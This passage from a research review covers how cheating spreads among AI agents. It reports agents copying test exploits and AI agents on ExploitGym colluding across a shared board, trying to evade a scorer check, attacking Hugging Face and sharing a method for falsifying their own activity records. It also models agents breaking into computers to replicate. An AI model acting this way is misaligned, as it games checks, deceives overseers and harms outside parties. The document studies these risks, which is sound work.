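Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 positions. In each, one planted agent cheated every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and live agents filled the rest. Every agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. On one problem, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share of live agents that cheated was 12% after three rounds.

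The planted cheater cannot have caused all the cheating. Its six neighbours make up only about 3% of the 191 live agents, so most of the 11% must have started cheating without a cheating neighbour. They may have done so because they saw honest teammates fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none cheated when the record was empty. The gap between 44% and 2% may also overstate how much agents copy each other, because agents in a network share a problem and agents cheat more often on some problems than on others.

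On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid counts an agent once per round, so there were probably about 760 distinct agents over four rounds. An exploit that spreads on one task may therefore fail to spread on another, even with a cheater planted in the network.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The companies ranked in the opposite order in the Meta and Duke experiments, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats readily and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. Because the model versions differ and Vaid's instructions explicitly prohibited cheating, neither study supports a general ranking of companies.

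The tasks were also unusually favourable to exploits. Honest solutions always failed, so every accepted submission on record was a cheat. This corresponds to u₀ = 0 in the theorem. Copying should be weaker when agents can usually pass by doing the work.

### Ideas that spread less easily

Agents do not copy everything they read. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one member of a six-agent coding team a belief and instructions to spread it. They used an evolutionary search to find wording that spread well, and counted another agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file.

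Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash and two other models adopted the idea that AI should dominate people, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Beliefs spread much less when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other member. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune to such beliefs.

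The accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments was harder to stop than the belief about whales, probably because copying an exploit helps an agent pass its own test, while adopting the belief does not benefit it. The two studies used different models and measures, so they do not show how large this difference is.

### How separate agents start to share

Developers may intend their agents to work independently, as in a set of restarts, but find that they do not. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model predict the outputs of hidden mathematical functions. Each copy worked in a private folder and was scored only on its own predictions. The researchers mentioned a message board in the instructions but did not ask the copies to use it or tell them who else was there.

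Stronger models tended to post more, though three of Anthropic's four models posted nothing. Google's Argon 4 gained the most from the board, with its average score rising from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.1 each. Agents posted more when they had more functions in common, and least when they could collect the most data on their own. Some agents communicated even without a board, after finding a note in a shared folder.

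The agents in this experiment shared honest findings, but an agent can post an exploit as easily as a data point. Sharing was most common when many agents had the same scorer and a task too hard to solve alone.

### Twelve hundred agents and one benchmark

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them came to pool their work.

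Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spread from one agent to another does not explain all of this growth, because OpenAI started more batches of agents on July 10 and 11.

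The agents were mainly looking for a general way to get a passing score on impossible tasks. Within hours they found one that would have worked, but they did not use it because they believed the scorer also checked how they had reached the answer. Although OpenAI had not set up such a check, the agents spent most of their later effort trying to get around it. Agents act on what they believe about a scorer, so a developer cannot judge the harm by looking only at the scorer's mistakes.

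The agents divided the work. One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents acted as recruiters and persuaded others that were low on budget to run experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks.

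These sacrifices let the group do things a lone agent could not. Some experiments produced information only after the agent that ran them had finished, so only other agents could use it. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. But the group found no general way around the imagined check before July 13, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack described below, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, so nobody knows whether they would have succeeded.

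About 700 agents also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. After others reported progress on July 11, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined. A method for falsifying parts of an agent's own activity record was also shared on the board, but it appeared in only about 7% of the transcripts.

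The incident shows how severe an outcome can become when agents combine their work. It harmed a company that had nothing to do with the benchmark run, which is worse than producing a worthless answer with a high score. But the agents were not a diverse population, since about 95% were copies of a single internal research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploits probably spread through both shared weights and the board. Shared weights gave the agents similar inclinations and perhaps helped them understand one another's very terse messages, while the board carried each discovery from one copy to the rest.

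The transcripts in METR's account came only from agents that had used the board, so there was no comparison group that worked alone. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes made errors and was one of the two models involved.

### Does a group need a minimum size?

In the branching model, each agent passes on an exploit at the same average rate, no matter how many agents already use it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) considers a case where the number of agents does matter, in which agents break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each period, a population of N agents loses a fraction μ of its members. If an attempt to gain access succeeds, the population grows by κ agents per existing member.

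When agents make their attempts independently, each with success probability q, the population grows if κq is above μ, whatever its size. When all N agents work on one attempt together, they succeed with probability p(N), and their chance of failure shrinks as the group grows:

$$1-p(N) = \left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N}\right)^{\beta}(1-p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here p_ref is the success rate that a tester measured with N_ref agents, and β describes how much each increase in numbers helps. The population now grows only above a critical size:

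$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. A group of 16 therefore shrinks, but a group larger than about 463 grows, with no change in any agent's ability. Doubling β would lower this threshold to about 86, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400.

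The same reasoning could apply to an exploit that needs many contributors, like the group projects on ExploitGym. Repeating a test with 16 agents might never produce the exploit, so developers have a reason to test agents in groups as large as the ones they plan to deploy. But nobody has measured such a threshold for real agents, either for growth in their numbers or for exploits.

The model also assumes that successful attempts always add agents in proportion to the group's size, that there are always enough computers, and that a larger group is no easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that the last assumption could fail, and it may already have failed once. On July 4, four days before the main message board appeared, OpenAI's agents crashed a shared system by overloading it, which led to a security investigation the next day.
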